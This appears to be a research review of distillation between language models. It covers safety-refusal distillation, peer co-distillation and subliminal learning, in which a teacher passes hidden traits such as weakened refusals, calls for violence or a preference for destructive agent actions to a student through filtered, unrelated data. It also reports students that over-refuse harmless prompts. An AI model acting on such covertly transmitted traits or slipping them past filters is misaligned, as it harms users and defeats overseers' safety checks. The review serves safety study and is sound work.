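| Up to 512 | 85.1% |
| Up to 1,024 | 82.8% |
| Adjusted during training | 86.1% |

The first 32 tokens produced most of the improvement, which supports the finding that early tokens matter most. Using 1,024 tokens instead of 512 lowered the score by about two points, so the teacher's late guidance did only limited harm. The method in the last row, EOPSA, starts with 128 tokens and allows more only when the rescue rate reaches 75%. It moved to 1,024 after 50 training steps, because the student had become safer and the teacher could more easily continue the beginnings of its responses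 safely.

EOPSA also limits the loss to tokens where the teacher's top choice suggests a turn towards caution, such as "But" where the student would write "The". About 8% of tokens accounted for 80% of the divergence between teacher and student, but Liu and colleagues classed 71% of those tokens as unrelated to safety. Much of the divergence is therefore in style rather than in the decision to refuse.

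With both limits, Qwen3-1.7B responded safely 91.2% of the time, compared with 88.7% for OPSA, and its training used an average of seven tokens per answer. But training only on function words such as "the" and "of" also raised the rate from 54.4% to 75.6%. Training on a few tokens changes weights that the whole model uses, so a token can help teach refusal without being about safety.

EOPSA didn't prevent over-refusal. On two sets of harmless prompts designed to test for it, the three main students refused 6% to 15% of prompts, while the original models refused 0.2% to 1.4%. All these safety figures come from fixed test sets. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also tested the method against PAIR and two other jailbreak attacks.

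### Refusals from a different model

A model can teach itself only the refusals it can already produce. Shang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Native Safety Travel?*, used a different model, SafeLM-1.7B, as the teacher. SafeLM-1.7B learned safety during pretraining, from web text that its developers had rewritten to remove or explain harmful content. Its refusals hold up well under later fine-tuning, which often weakens refusals that a model learned after pretraining. They tested whether a student model could acquire this durability.

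Students wrote answers to the kind of text used in SafeLM's pretraining and learned from its soft outputs. The distillation loss was reverse KL for SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM's counterpart without safety pretraining, and a different measure for two larger Llama models. It had a weight of 0.7, and the rest went to ordinary instruction and safety data. Shang and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on school-level maths problems. The table shows the average share of harmful requests that succeeded on four tests:

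| Model and source of safety training | Before maths training | After |
|---|---|---|
| SafeLM-1.7B itself | 0.16% | 0.80% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, no teacher | 2.58% | 14.16% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, SafeLM scoring its answers | 0.16% | 5.16% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, text written by SafeLM | 0.31% | 15.47% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, teacher without safety pretraining | 1.78% | 15.82% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, no teacher | 0.55% | 18.74% |
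| Llama-3.2-3B, SafeLM scoring its answers | 1.70% | 11.57% |
| Llama-3-8B, no teacher | 0.47% | 16.66% |
| Llama-3-8B, SafeLM scoring its answers | 0.44% | 11.86% |

All the SmolLM2 students looked safe before the maths training. Afterwards, only the student that had learned from SafeLM using answers it had written itself stayed fairly safe. The student that learned from SafeLM's text did no better than one with no teacher, but it was also trained with forward KL instead of reverse KL, so the source of the text may not be the only cause of the difference.

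The student didn't pick up SafeLM's poor general ability. It averaged 48.2% on four tests of knowledge and reasoning, compared with 27.4% for SafeLM. Refusal and ability can therefore transfer separately, at least when the student also trains on other data.

The Llama models split text into different tokens from SafeLM, so reverse KL can't compare their soft outputs directly. Shang and colleagues grouped tokens that cover the same stretch of text and multiplied the probabilities within each group. If one model writes "refuse" as a single token with probability 0.4, and another writes "ref" with 0.5 and then "use" with 0.8, both give the word a probability of 0.4. For tokens that both models have, the loss was the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a relative of KL. For the rest, it was the difference between the two models' probabilities, sorted by size. Pairing tokens by position instead of grouping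 them left Llama-3.2-3B with a success rate of 23.58% after the maths training, worse than having no teacher.

The benefit faded when the later fine-tuning included harmful examples. In another test, after fine-tuning without harmful examples, harmful requests succeeded 21.4% of the time with SafeLM's SmolLM2 student and 38.4% with the SmolLM2 model that had no teacher. The rates were 51.0% and 57.4% when harmful examples made up 10% of the data, and about equal at 20% or more. SafeLM's own rate was still 23.2% when 20% of the data was harmful, so the student had acquired only part of its durability. This fine-tuning does attack the trained model's weights, but the test requests came from fixed sets and included no jailbreaks.

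### A chosen teacher compared with a peer

In all four papers, the researchers chose or built a teacher that was safer than the student, and they didn't train the teacher on the student's outputs. Models that learn from each other as peers have neither advantage. If two identical models exchanged soft outputs without any safety instruction, their probabilities would match, so neither would learn anything. If one model were safer, training on its partner's outputs could also make it refuse fewer harmful requests, and nobody has shown that SafeLM would keep its refusals if it trained on a student's outputs.

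Developers could give each peer a safety instruction while it scores the other's answers. This might work at first, but it depends on the peer's ability to refuse, which could change as its weights change. The rescue rate also suggests that a peer that reads the beginning of a harmful answer may give high probability to continuing it, and so teach its partner to comply. Keeping answers short early in training would reduce this risk.

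This influence can also help. When Liu and colleagues had the teacher write a safe beginning and the student finish it, longer beginnings made the student's answers safer. Peers that learn from each other's text as well as their soft outputs might benefit if the safer one writes first.

Over-refusal could spread more easily between peers than it did in *SafeSteer*, where the student never trained on the teacher's responses to harmless prompts. Peers that learn general tasks together exchange soft outputs mostly on harmless prompts, so if one refuses too many of them, the other learns directly from those refusals.

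## Two language models that teach each other

In 2026, several groups trained language models to learn from each other, so the evidence now comes closer to covering true peers. The two main methods, on-policy co-distillation and shared residual distillation, improved accuracy on science and maths questions. Neither paper measured refusals, robustness or calibration, so the effects of this training on them can only be inferred.

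### Feedback from a partner

*Be My Tutor*, a June 2026 paper from the Korean university KAIST, describes on-policy co-distillation (OPCoD). The KAIST team made three students by fine-tuning copies of Qwen3-8B on chemistry, physics or materials science. They then trained the students in pairs on questions from both partners' subjects:

1. One student answers a question eight times without help.
2. Its partner, whose weights stay frozen for now, reads each answer and writes short feedback on it.
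3. A slowly updated copy of the student reads the question, one of the student's own correct answers (if it has any) and the feedback. The copy then scores each token of the student's answer.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the copy's, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence.
5. After a set number of steps, the two students swap roles.

The loss never uses the partner's probabilities, so a habit such as refusing could pass between partners only if the wording of the feedback changed what the student's copy would write.

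Bad feedback can spoil a good answer, so a gate decides at the start of each round whether each partner may give any. It adds up how far the partner falls short of the better student in each subject:

$$\Delta^i = \sum_{d} \frac{s_d^* - s_d^i}{s_d^*}$$

Here $s_d^i$ is student $i$'s validation score in subject $d$, and $s_d^*$ is the higher of the two students' scores. A student whose total exceeds 0.2 gives no feedback in that round, so its partner learns only from its own correct answers. If one student scores 100 and 70 in two subjects and the other scores 70 and 100, each has a total of 0.3 and neither gives feedback.

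The team also found that feedback made some correct answers wrong, even when it came from partners that would pass the gate. This happened to 2.77% of correct answers with these partners and 6.53% with partners that would fail. On the hardest questions, the rates were 13.79% and 21.88%.

A further check, called anchoring, keeps the feedback on topic. Without it, one partner responded to a question about a damped oscillator by discussing the density and stability of materials. With anchoring, the partner must first copy a key technical term from the question, and the algorithm discards the feedback if the question doesn't contain that term. The algorithm also removes phrases that give away the answer. About 73% of feedback passed at the start of training and 75% at the end. About 2.5% failed because the term wasn't in the question. Most of the other rejected feedback had no usable term, so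 the filter mainly caught formatting failures. It doesn't check whether the feedback is correct, and the team warns that a malicious partner could plant misleading advice.

### Science results by pair

The table shows each student's accuracy in percent, averaged over 16 answers per question. "Alone" means the student trained on the same questions without a partner, using SDPO, the form of self-distillation in which a model learns from its own successful attempts.

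| Student (partner) | Own subject: start | Alone | OPCoD | Partner's subject: start | Alone | OPCoD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Materials (physics) | 65.1 | 62.2 | 70.5 | 48.1 | 52.3 | 55.3 |
| Physics (materials) | 51.6 | 51.9 | 54.3 | 56.0 | 58.8 | 66.1 |
| Chemistry (materials) | 56.3 | 70.9 | 71.3 | 56.1 | 65.8 | 69.8 |
| Materials (chemistry) | 65.1 | 60.0 | 66.4 | 37.6 | 55.4 | 57.5 |
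| Physics (chemistry) | 51.6 | 51.1 | 54.1 | 37.3 | 56.7 | 58.9 |
| Chemistry (physics) | 56.3 | 69.9 | 70.2 | 48.6 | 56.4 | 58.8 |

All six students improved in both subjects with OPCoD, while three got worse in their own subject when they trained alone. OPCoD beat GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that rewards correct answers, in all twelve comparisons, though by only 0.1 and 0.2 points in two of them.

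The teaching may have gone mostly one way in two of the pairs. With the starting scores in the table, the gate's formula gives totals of 0.34 for the physics student and 0.33 for the materials student when each is paired with the chemistry student, well above the limit of 0.2. With the final scores, both totals are still 0.24. The gate uses validation scores, which may differ from those in the table, and the team doesn't report the gate's decisions for each round. But if the gate stayed shut, the chemistry student never received feedback in either pair.

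In that case, OPCoD would have trained the chemistry student in the same way as SDPO. Yet with OPCoD the student scored four points higher in materials science and 2.4 points higher in physics. Either the gate opened later or part of OPCoD's lead has another cause, such as chance. The physics and materials pair is better evidence of two-way teaching, because both students had totals below 0.2 at the start and end.

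Feedback seems to help the students that receive it. Without feedback, the physics student in the physics and chemistry pair ended up worse at physics than it began. Ungated feedback improved both of its scores, and gated feedback improved them more.

### Two copies that score each other

Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Policy Distillation*, come closer to mutual learning, because each model learns from the other's probabilities. They began with two copies of Qwen3-VL-4B, a model that reads text and images. One copy practised written maths problems and the other image problems, both with reinforcement learning. At intervals, each copy also answered the other's problems, and the other scored every token:

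$$\delta_t = \log p_{\text{partner}}(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)$$

Training makes the token $y_t$ more likely if its score is positive and less likely if it is negative. Gu and colleagues write the general distillation loss as forward KL, but applying this score to text the student wrote corresponds to reverse KL.

| Training | Text reasoning | Image reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 55.78% | 54.00% |
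| Text specialist alone | 57.89% | 54.88% |
| Image specialist alone | 55.51% | 55.76% |
| Finished text specialist teaches image specialist | 56.09% | 56.44% |
| Finished image specialist teaches text specialist | 56.23% | 55.99% |
| Text copy after mutual training | 58.61% | 56.26% |
| Image copy after mutual training | 57.17% | 56.78% |
| Both copies merged into one model | 58.76% | 56.97% |

Each copy did better on its own kind of problem than the specialist that had trained alone. When only one copy learned from the other, the merged model's average over all the tests fell by about 0.7 points, whichever copy did the learning. The gains are small, and the results cover only reasoning accuracy.

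Gu and colleagues attribute the benefit to the copies staying similar. The overlap between the copies' ten most likely next tokens remained above 90% throughout mutual training but fell steadily when they trained separately. In a smaller experiment with a fixed teacher, students whose likely tokens overlapped more with the teacher's gained more from distillation. The method alternates between separate practice and exchange so that the copies still differ enough to learn from each other.

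Models can also learn from each other without matching probabilities. In *Experience Sharing in Mutual Reinforcement Learning for Heterogeneous Language Models*, Liu, Ram and colleagues (2026) let models from different families exchange answers and rewards. In one version, a model that fails a problem trains on a partner's answer that has passed an automatic check. Using this method for refusals would require a check that identifies which requests a model should refuse.

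### Answers nobody has checked

Some papers use "peer" to mean one of several answers written by the same model. In October, *Learning from Unverified Peers via Shared Residual Distillation* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026) introduced shared residual distillation, which has only one student and uses a frozen copy of the original model as the teacher. The student answers each maths problem four times. Two answers serve as "peers", and the student trains on the other two.

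The teacher scores each token the student wrote under four conditions: with no extra text, with each peer answer in view, and with an answer to an unrelated problem in view. The last condition is a control for the effect of simply seeing a solution. For each possible next token $v$, the algorithm measures how much each peer answer changes the log-probability relative to the control, then subtracts the average change over all tokens. Call the results $\delta_1(v)$ and $\delta_2(v)$. If they have the same sign, the algorithm keeps the smaller change, and otherwise it keeps none. Changes of +2.0 and +0.5 become +0.5, while +2.0 and −0.5 become zero. With $r(v)$ as the change it keeps and $q_0$ as the teacher's output with no extra text, the target is

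$$q(v) \propto q_0(v)\, e^{r(v)}$$

The student learns to match this target through a version of forward KL that limits how much any one token can contribute.

A peer answer can be useful even when its final answer is wrong. In one problem that involved writing the numbers from 0 to 127 in binary, the student was about to write that each has 8 digits instead of 7. The teacher gave "7" a probability of 18% with no extra text, but over 99.8% when shown either of two peer answers. Both peer answers gave the correct number of digits but made arithmetic mistakes later. When Chen and colleagues changed only that token to "7", the model solved the problem.

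They also chose peer answers by correctness and trained Qwen3-4B on each kind of pair. The scores below are averages over three years of AIME, the maths competition:

| Peer answers | AIME score |
|---|---|
| No training | 19.07% |
| Both right | 39.07% |
| One right, one wrong | 40.83% |
| Both wrong | 43.43% |

The improvement occurred even when the peers were wrong. The three groups trained on different problems and different amounts of text, so the scores don't show that wrong peers are better than right ones. Chen and colleagues treat the comparison as descriptive only. A run that used answers of the same length without selecting for correctness scored 41.11%, in the middle of the range.

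Agreement between the peers may also matter less than the method's name suggests. When Chen and colleagues kept only changes with matching signs but averaged their sizes, the score was 37.50%. Averaging the changes and discarding the same number at random gave 38.61%. The full method, which always takes the smaller change, reached 45.46%. Both averaged versions therefore achieved most of the full method's gain over the untrained model's 19.07%, and taking the smaller change added about eight points. The score then fell to 31.85% when training continued from 50 to 100 steps.

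Two answers from one model can share a mistake, which the agreement rule would keep. Chen and colleagues tested maths, instruction-following and general knowledge, but a model could keep those abilities and still stop refusing requests it should refuse, or become overconfident. The binary example is a reason to check calibration in particular, because the teacher became much more confident after seeing a peer's answer.

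Wrong answers can do more harm in other methods. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2026) also uses several attempts by one model, but an automatic check marks each attempt before the teacher sees it. When the teacher saw two successes and one failure, Qwen3-8B's score on chemistry questions rose from 43.0% to 74.3%. When the teacher saw only one failure, the score fell to 35.7%, although the same kind of hint improved the model's programming. The paper applies a calibration measure, the Brier score, to the teacher's scores but not to the trained student's confidence.

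### Two peers that disagree about refusing

None of these experiments covers a harmful prompt that one peer refuses and the other answers. This report illustrates that case with invented numbers. Peer A refuses the prompt with probability 0.95 and peer B with probability 0.30. Each peer's only trainable parameter is its log-odds of refusing, $z = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which starts at 2.94 for A and −0.85 for B. Both peers repeatedly take small steps at the same rate to match each other, with no other loss.

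Let $p$ be the learner's probability of refusing and $q$ its partner's. The forward KL divergence is

$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p) = q\log\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\log\frac{1-q}{1-p}$$

Its derivative with respect to $p$ is $(p-q)/(p(1-p))$. Since $p$ changes with $z$ at the rate $p(1-p)$, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(q\,\|\,p)}{\partial z} = p - q$$

This is 0.65 for A and −0.65 for B. A's log-odds fall exactly as fast as B's rise, so their sum stays at 2.10. The peers agree when each has log-odds of 1.05, half the sum, which is a refusal probability of 0.74.

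For reverse KL, the learner's probabilities come first. The derivative with respect to $p$ is then the difference between the two log-odds, and the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial D_{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}{\partial z} = p(1-p)\,(z - z')$$

where $z'$ is the partner's log-odds. The difference is 3.79 at the start. Multiplying by $p(1-p)$ gives a step of 0.18 for A and 0.80 for B, so the less certain peer moves more than four times as fast. The sum of the log-odds is no longer constant, but the sum of $z + \sinh z$ over the two peers is, because the derivative of $z + \sinh z$ is $1/(2p(1-p))$, which cancels the difference in speed. That sum is 10.62. Each peer ends with half of it, which means log-odds of 1.93 and a refusal probability of about 0.87.

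| A's refusal probability at start | B's refusal probability at start | Both at end, forward KL | Both at end, reverse KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.30 | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the second row, A is still the safer peer, but B is now more certain. A's refusal probability drops from 0.70 to 0.26 under forward KL and to 0.13 under reverse KL. Matching favours the more certain peer, whether or not it is safer. Reverse KL strengthens this effect because a nearly certain peer hardly moves.

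Once the peers agree, the matching loss is zero whatever their refusal rate, so it doesn't hold them at that rate, and another loss can determine where they end up. If A also trains on a refusal label for this prompt, the label adds a small upward push to A's log-odds of refusing for as long as A sometimes complies. B follows A, so both eventually refuse almost every time. A loss that rewarded compliance in just one peer would pull both the other way. Freezing A, as when a safer copy is used as a teacher, would also raise refusals, because B's refusal rate would then rise to 0.95.

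Real models use the same weights for every prompt rather than a separate number for each. According to *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), training a model to refuse some harmful prompts spreads refusal to similar ones, and the probability of refusing ordinary prompts also rose to about 10% during early and middle training. Matching on one prompt could therefore improve refusals on others or cause over-refusal. Shared weights also mean that steps of equal size in the weights can change two models' log-odds by different amounts, and that training on unrelated text can weaken refusals at the same time.

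Because the log-odds are free, each peer can also match the other exactly, which real models may not be able to do. *Learning What to Distill* (2026) notes that reverse KL can make a student more certain than its teacher, which can't happen in this calculation.

The calculation also applies only if the peers exchange the harmful prompt. OPCoD's students exchanged science questions, and Gu and colleagues' copies exchanged maths and image problems, so any change in their refusals would have been a side effect.

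## Traits that pass through unrelated data

Peers that exchange only maths or science questions might still change each other's refusals, and research on subliminal learning suggests that these changes would not be random. In subliminal learning, a student trained on a teacher's outputs about one subject picks up the teacher's behaviour in another, although the outputs contain no visible sign of that behaviour.

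### Owls and harmful answers

Cloud, Le and colleagues described the effect in 2025. They told a GPT-4.1 model that it loved owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned an unaltered copy of the model on the remaining lists. Hughes (2026) reports in *'The best solution is to murder him in his sleep'* that the fine-tuned copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% for control models.

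That title quotes a different student, which was trained on number lists from a teacher that had been trained to behave harmfully. As MeteoWeb's *L'intelligenza artificiale e il contagio invisibile* (2026) reports, Cloud and colleagues had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666 and 911, from the lists. The student still called for violence and crime.

### Why the starting weights matter

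Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about models that share starting weights. For a student that reduces the squared difference between its outputs and the teacher's, the argument runs as follows:

1. Both models start with the weights $\theta_0$. The teacher takes one small training step, $\Delta_T = -\epsilon \nabla L_T(\theta_0)$, where $L_T$ is the loss for the trait, such as loving owls.
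2. This changes the teacher's output on an unrelated input by about $J\Delta_T$. The matrix $J$ records how much each output changes when each weight changes.
3. The student takes a step towards the teacher's output, $\Delta_S = \eta J^\top J \Delta_T$, where $\eta$ is the step size.
4. The student's step changes the trait loss by about

$$\nabla L_T \cdot \Delta_S = -\frac{\eta}{\epsilon}\,\|J\Delta_T\|^2 \le 0$$

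A small step towards the teacher's outputs never moves the student away from what the teacher learned, whatever the input is about, because a squared length can't be negative.

Suppose a model has two weights, and training moved the teacher's by 3 and 1. Its output on some list of numbers changes with the weights at rates $J = (1, -2)$, so the output rises by $3 - 2 = 1$. To raise its own output, the student moves its weights in the direction $(1, -2)$. Its second weight moves in the opposite direction to the teacher's, but the dot product of the student's direction and the teacher's step is still positive, at $3 \times 1 + 1 \times (-2) = 1$.

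A student with different starting weights has a different $J$, so the two matrices no longer combine into a square. If the student's $J$ were $(-2, 1)$, the overlap would be $-5$. The trait would also depend on the student's weights in a different way, so the step could either help or harm.

The theorem fixes the direction of the change but not its size. If the teacher's training didn't affect its outputs on the exchanged inputs, $J\Delta_T$ is zero and nothing passes. The theorem also assumes one small step, whereas real training takes thousands. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to many steps and finds that a helpful component of this form persists, but the simple squared expression does not.

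### Digits learned from noise

A small experiment by Cloud and colleagues shows the effect without any language. Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated it with 100 random seeds in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*. Their network had one output for each of the ten digits and three spare outputs with no meaning. The teacher learned to classify MNIST digits using only the digit outputs. The student started from the same initial weights as the teacher and trained only on random noise to match the teacher's three spare outputs.

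The student never trained on a digit or a label, but it classified 55.28% of the test digits correctly on average, compared with 10% for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26% to 76%. On 78% of training steps, the change that helped the student match the spare outputs also improved digit classification, though the overlap was tiny (average cosine similarity 0.0075). When Kitkana and Arora removed the overlapping part from each step, accuracy fell to 10.14%, but the student still matched the spare outputs about as well. This is good evidence that the effect of the theorem's mechanism can build up over many steps.

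Training on noise and spare outputs makes this kind of transfer unusually easy. In *Quantum Subliminal Learning*, Zhang and Chen (2026) tested a case closer to ordinary distillation. Their teacher classified digits and clothing but had learned to confuse trousers with sandals. The student started as a copy of the teacher without this fault and was trained to match only the teacher's digit outputs on images of digits. Two small convolutional networks, a common design for images, passed on almost none of the fault. A very narrow network of a simpler design passed on about 41% of it, and wider ones passed on less. Two copies of an image classifier that exchange ordinary outputs on ordinary images may therefore pass few hidden faults to each other, even though they meet the theorem's condition.

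### Transfer between different models

Cloud and colleagues found that the effect largely disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) propose that an instruction to love cats acts much like a fixed vector added to the teacher's activations, and that training on the teacher's numbers gives the student a similar vector. When they removed the vector from the teacher while it wrote the numbers, nearly all of the transfer disappeared. Other models represent the same idea with different vectors, and adding a model's own vector for a trait made it worse at predicting numbers written by a different model with that trait.

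The vector account also helps to explain why only some traits pass. Blank and colleagues tested 16 animals on Qwen2.5-7B. For four of them, adding the vector directly to the model never changed its stated preference, and subliminal learning failed for the same four. However, *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that a student can also learn to predict the outputs of a random network from the teacher's unrelated answers. A single vector seems unlikely to hold that skill, which suggests that the vector account is incomplete.

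The signal appears to sit in a few tokens. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) compares how likely each token in a text is with and without a trait. Five tokens accounted for about 71% of the total difference for a malicious trait and 67% for a love of owls. In *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) changed models' favourite animal without a teacher, by training them on random numbers with chosen numbers left out. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs of one model, which fits the finding that the signal depends on particular weights.

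### How fragile the effect is

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect in language models depends on details of training. It appeared when they trained with LoRA, rose and then fell as they made LoRA's added matrices larger, and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede a conversation). One student named the wolf 50.4% of the time under the training prompt and 12.9% with an empty prompt, compared with 8.9% before training.

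Blank and colleagues also found subliminal learning only with LoRA. In their tests, it required an optimiser that adjusts the step size for each weight and did not occur with plain gradient descent. The theorem describes plain gradient descent on all the weights, but these language models showed no transfer under those conditions. The theorem still explains the digit classifiers well, but it explains language models less well.

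Nief and colleagues found no transfer of preferences through numbers in Llama 3.1. Two studies of harmful behaviour did find transfer in that model, but they used meaningful text, which can carry a trait in more ordinary ways.

### Soft outputs compared with text

Most of this work trains students on text. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, also tested soft outputs and on-policy distillation. They trained teachers to give harmful answers on one kind of task, such as medical advice. The students started from the original, safe model. When a teacher wrote the training text, another model removed anything harmful from it. The table shows how often students based on Llama-3.1-8B gave coherent but harmful answers:

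| What the student learned from | General prompts | Maths problems |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher's text | 57.6% | 25.6% |
| Teacher's soft outputs on that text | 71.5% | 31.8% |
| Teacher's scores for the student's own text | 67.2% | 24.5% |

The original model's rate was 6.7% and the teachers' was 83.3%. Soft outputs passed on more of the harm than text did, so peers that match soft outputs may be more exposed than the number experiments suggest. On-policy distillation also passed on the harm, even though the student trained only on its own answers. In a similar test with another model, a filter removed the student's harmful answers during training, but harmful behaviour still passed at the same rate.

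The general prompts asked for advice, tutoring, criticism and summaries, so they weren't unrelated to the harm. The maths problems are a better test of subliminal learning. Training on them passed on much less of the harmful behaviour, even though there were over six times as many examples. But matching a harmful teacher's soft outputs on the dataset's own correct solutions still produced a rate of 21.8%. Neither model wrote those solutions, so only the teacher's probabilities could have passed on its behaviour.

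A teacher can also influence a student by giving each of its answers a single score. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a judge with a hidden preference passed that preference to a student by scoring the student's outputs. The experiments detected no transfer when the judge and student had different base models.

### How much of a weakened refusal passes

In *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, König, Kazmi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a teacher's weakened refusals transfer to a student. They made the teacher less likely to refuse by shifting its internal activations at five evenly spaced strengths. For each strength, they trained a student from the same original model on the teacher's answers to harmless prompts. They trained a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers to the same prompts.

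They then gave every model 100 harmful requests. The transfer ratio is the student's loss of safety as a share of the teacher's:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{student's unsafe rate} - \text{control student's unsafe rate}}{\text{altered teacher's unsafe rate} - \text{original teacher's unsafe rate}}$$

A ratio of 0 means that none of the teacher's loss of safety passed to the student, and 1 means that the student lost as much safety as the teacher. For the strongest alteration to Qwen2.5-7B, the ratio is $(60 - 6)/(92 - 4) = 0.61$.

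| Strength of alteration | Llama-2-7B: teacher | Student | Ratio | Qwen2.5-7B: teacher | Student | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (control) | 1% | 2% | – | 4% | 6% | – |
| 2 | 14% | 1% | −0.08 | 23% | 12% | 0.32 |
| 3 | 45% | 5% | 0.07 | 59% | 25% | 0.35 |
| 4 | 94% | 25% | 0.25 | 83% | 41% | 0.44 |
| 5 | 97% | 33% | 0.32 | 92% | 60% | 0.61 |

The table leaves out the weakest alteration, which changed the teachers too little to give a reliable ratio. Llama-2's students stayed safe until their teacher had lost nearly all its refusals, while Qwen's became less safe from strength 2 onwards.

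The control students trained on the same harmless prompts and stayed almost as safe as the original models, which rules out the explanation that any fine-tuning weakens refusals. The experiment with o1-mini's refusals lacked this comparison. König and colleagues did not check the teacher's harmless answers for visible signs of the change. A model with weakened refusals might write fewer warnings or sound more eager to help, and a student could copy that tone. A control teacher with an equally large but random shift would also help show whether the effect is specific to refusal.

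Each figure comes from one training run and one automatic judge. All the students trained with a form of LoRA, so the ratios may not apply when training updates every weight.

### Destructive actions after filtering

In *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, Dang, Xie and Younis (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. They trained a teacher to prefer destructive actions, such as deleting a file, over safer ones, such as archiving it. The teacher then wrote 400 short plans for tasks that never called for deletion. A filter discarded every plan that named a destructive tool or contained a word such as "remove" or "wipe", and the student trained on the rest.

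Dang and colleagues tested the students in two ways. In one, the model chose an action for each of 100 ambiguous tasks, such as "dealing with a suspicious file". In the other, it could investigate first and its actions took effect. They also trained two kinds of control student, one from a teacher that had learned random harmless tasks and one from a teacher that had learned reversible actions in the same format. All the models in this table are versions of Llama-3.1-8B:

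| Model | Destructive first choice | Episodes that ended in destruction |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.2% | 6.4% |
| Student of random-task teacher | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Student of reversible-action teacher | 6.9% | 11.2% |
| Student of destructive teacher | 35.5% | 33.9% |

Part of the rise in the first test did not come from the teacher's bias. The training plans were short and went straight to an action, so even the control students learned to act without investigating. When investigation was possible, the control students ended far fewer episodes in destruction than the biased teacher's student did. The size of the effect is very uncertain because the three runs behind the 35.5% average gave 59.8%, 8.8% and 37.8%.

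Adding a language model told to flag any hint of destructive intent didn't help. It removed only one of 1,200 plans, and the average rate rose to 41.8%. Filtering itself may have carried the signal, because it discarded between 39% and 84% of the biased teacher's plans and almost none of the controls', so the remaining set covered fewer tasks. Students tended to be more destructive where filtering had removed more plans, but this could be chance. Larger models lost less data and still became more destructive.

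Shared starting weights can't fully explain the result, because the bias also passed between models of different sizes. A three-billion-parameter student with an eight-billion-parameter teacher ended 40.9% of episodes in destruction, up from 25.0% before training. The evidence for transfer to another model family is weaker. A Qwen student's destructive first choices rose by 9.3 points on average, less than the 15.2-point rise for Llama with an unbiased teacher. There was no Qwen control student, so the Qwen rise may not reflect the teacher's bias.

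*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can pass between different models when the questions cover a broad range of subjects. Shared weights therefore seem to matter most when the data is narrow and meaningless, such as a list of numbers.

### Whether safe traits pass too

The theorem applies to both safe and unsafe traits, because $L_T$ can be any loss. Training on the outputs of a teacher that has learned to refuse harmful requests should move a student with the same starting weights towards refusal, provided the teacher's change shows in the outputs the student trains on.

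No one seems to have tested whether safe behaviour passes through unrelated data with all signs of safety removed. Askin and colleagues came closest when they took students that had learned harmful behaviour and trained them further with a safe teacher. Harmful answers fell to about the original model's rate, whether the students learned from text, soft outputs or scores for their own answers. A safe teacher thus had a more complete effect than a harmful one. But the safe teacher's text was unfiltered, and the students had been safe before, so the training may only have undone a recent change. Dang and colleagues found that a preference for reversible actions passed strongly from teacher to student, but their filter removed only destructive words, so the student could have copied the preference directly.

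Refusal may also be harder to pass on than compliance. A constant shift in a model's activations can make it comply with nearly everything, which is enough to make it unsafe. The opposite shift made the teacher in *SafeSteer* refuse almost every harmless instruction. A safe model has to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. If subliminal learning mainly passes on constant shifts, a student might learn to refuse too much instead of learning to tell the difference. None of these studies measured whether this happens.

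A student model may not always learn whether its teacher likes or dislikes something. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), a student's representations of images moved towards the subject of the teacher's preference whether the teacher loved or hated it. *Imprinting* (2026) compares two versions of one model and finds that the harm-avoiding version's bias shows mainly in function words, such as "the" and "of", while the harm-accepting version's bias shows more in content words. Even if both traits can pass to a student, a given set of training text may not transmit them equally well.

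### Peers with the same starting weights

On-policy self-distillation meets the theorem's condition because the teacher and student are the same model with different instructions. Two fine-tuned copies of one base model also meet it, such as the text and image specialists that Gu and colleagues trained together. The condition fails for image classifiers that learn from each other after separate random initializations, and for born-again networks, whose second generation is also randomly initialized. Traits can still pass between such networks, as robustness did from some fixed teachers, but no theorem gives the direction.

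If copies train apart for a long time, the theorem's protection may no longer hold, or the risk it describes may no longer apply. In Zhang and Chen's experiments with spare outputs, transfer weakened once the teacher had moved too far from the shared starting point. Gu and colleagues' method keeps its copies similar, so traits can probably still pass between them through unrelated data.

The teacher was fixed in all these studies, so what happens when influence runs both ways is an inference. The theorem's approximation gives a rough answer. Suppose training has moved peer A's weights by $a$ from the shared start and peer B's by $b$. If both take small steps of the same size to match each other, their changes are

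$$\Delta_A = \eta J^\top J (b - a), \qquad \Delta_B = \eta J^\top J (a - b)$$

The two peers' weight updates are equal and opposite, so the average of their weights stays the same. If A's refusals have weakened and B is unaltered, only the part of that change that shows in the exchanged outputs is shared. A recovers half of that part, and B takes on the other half. A student learning from a fixed teacher could eventually take on all of it.

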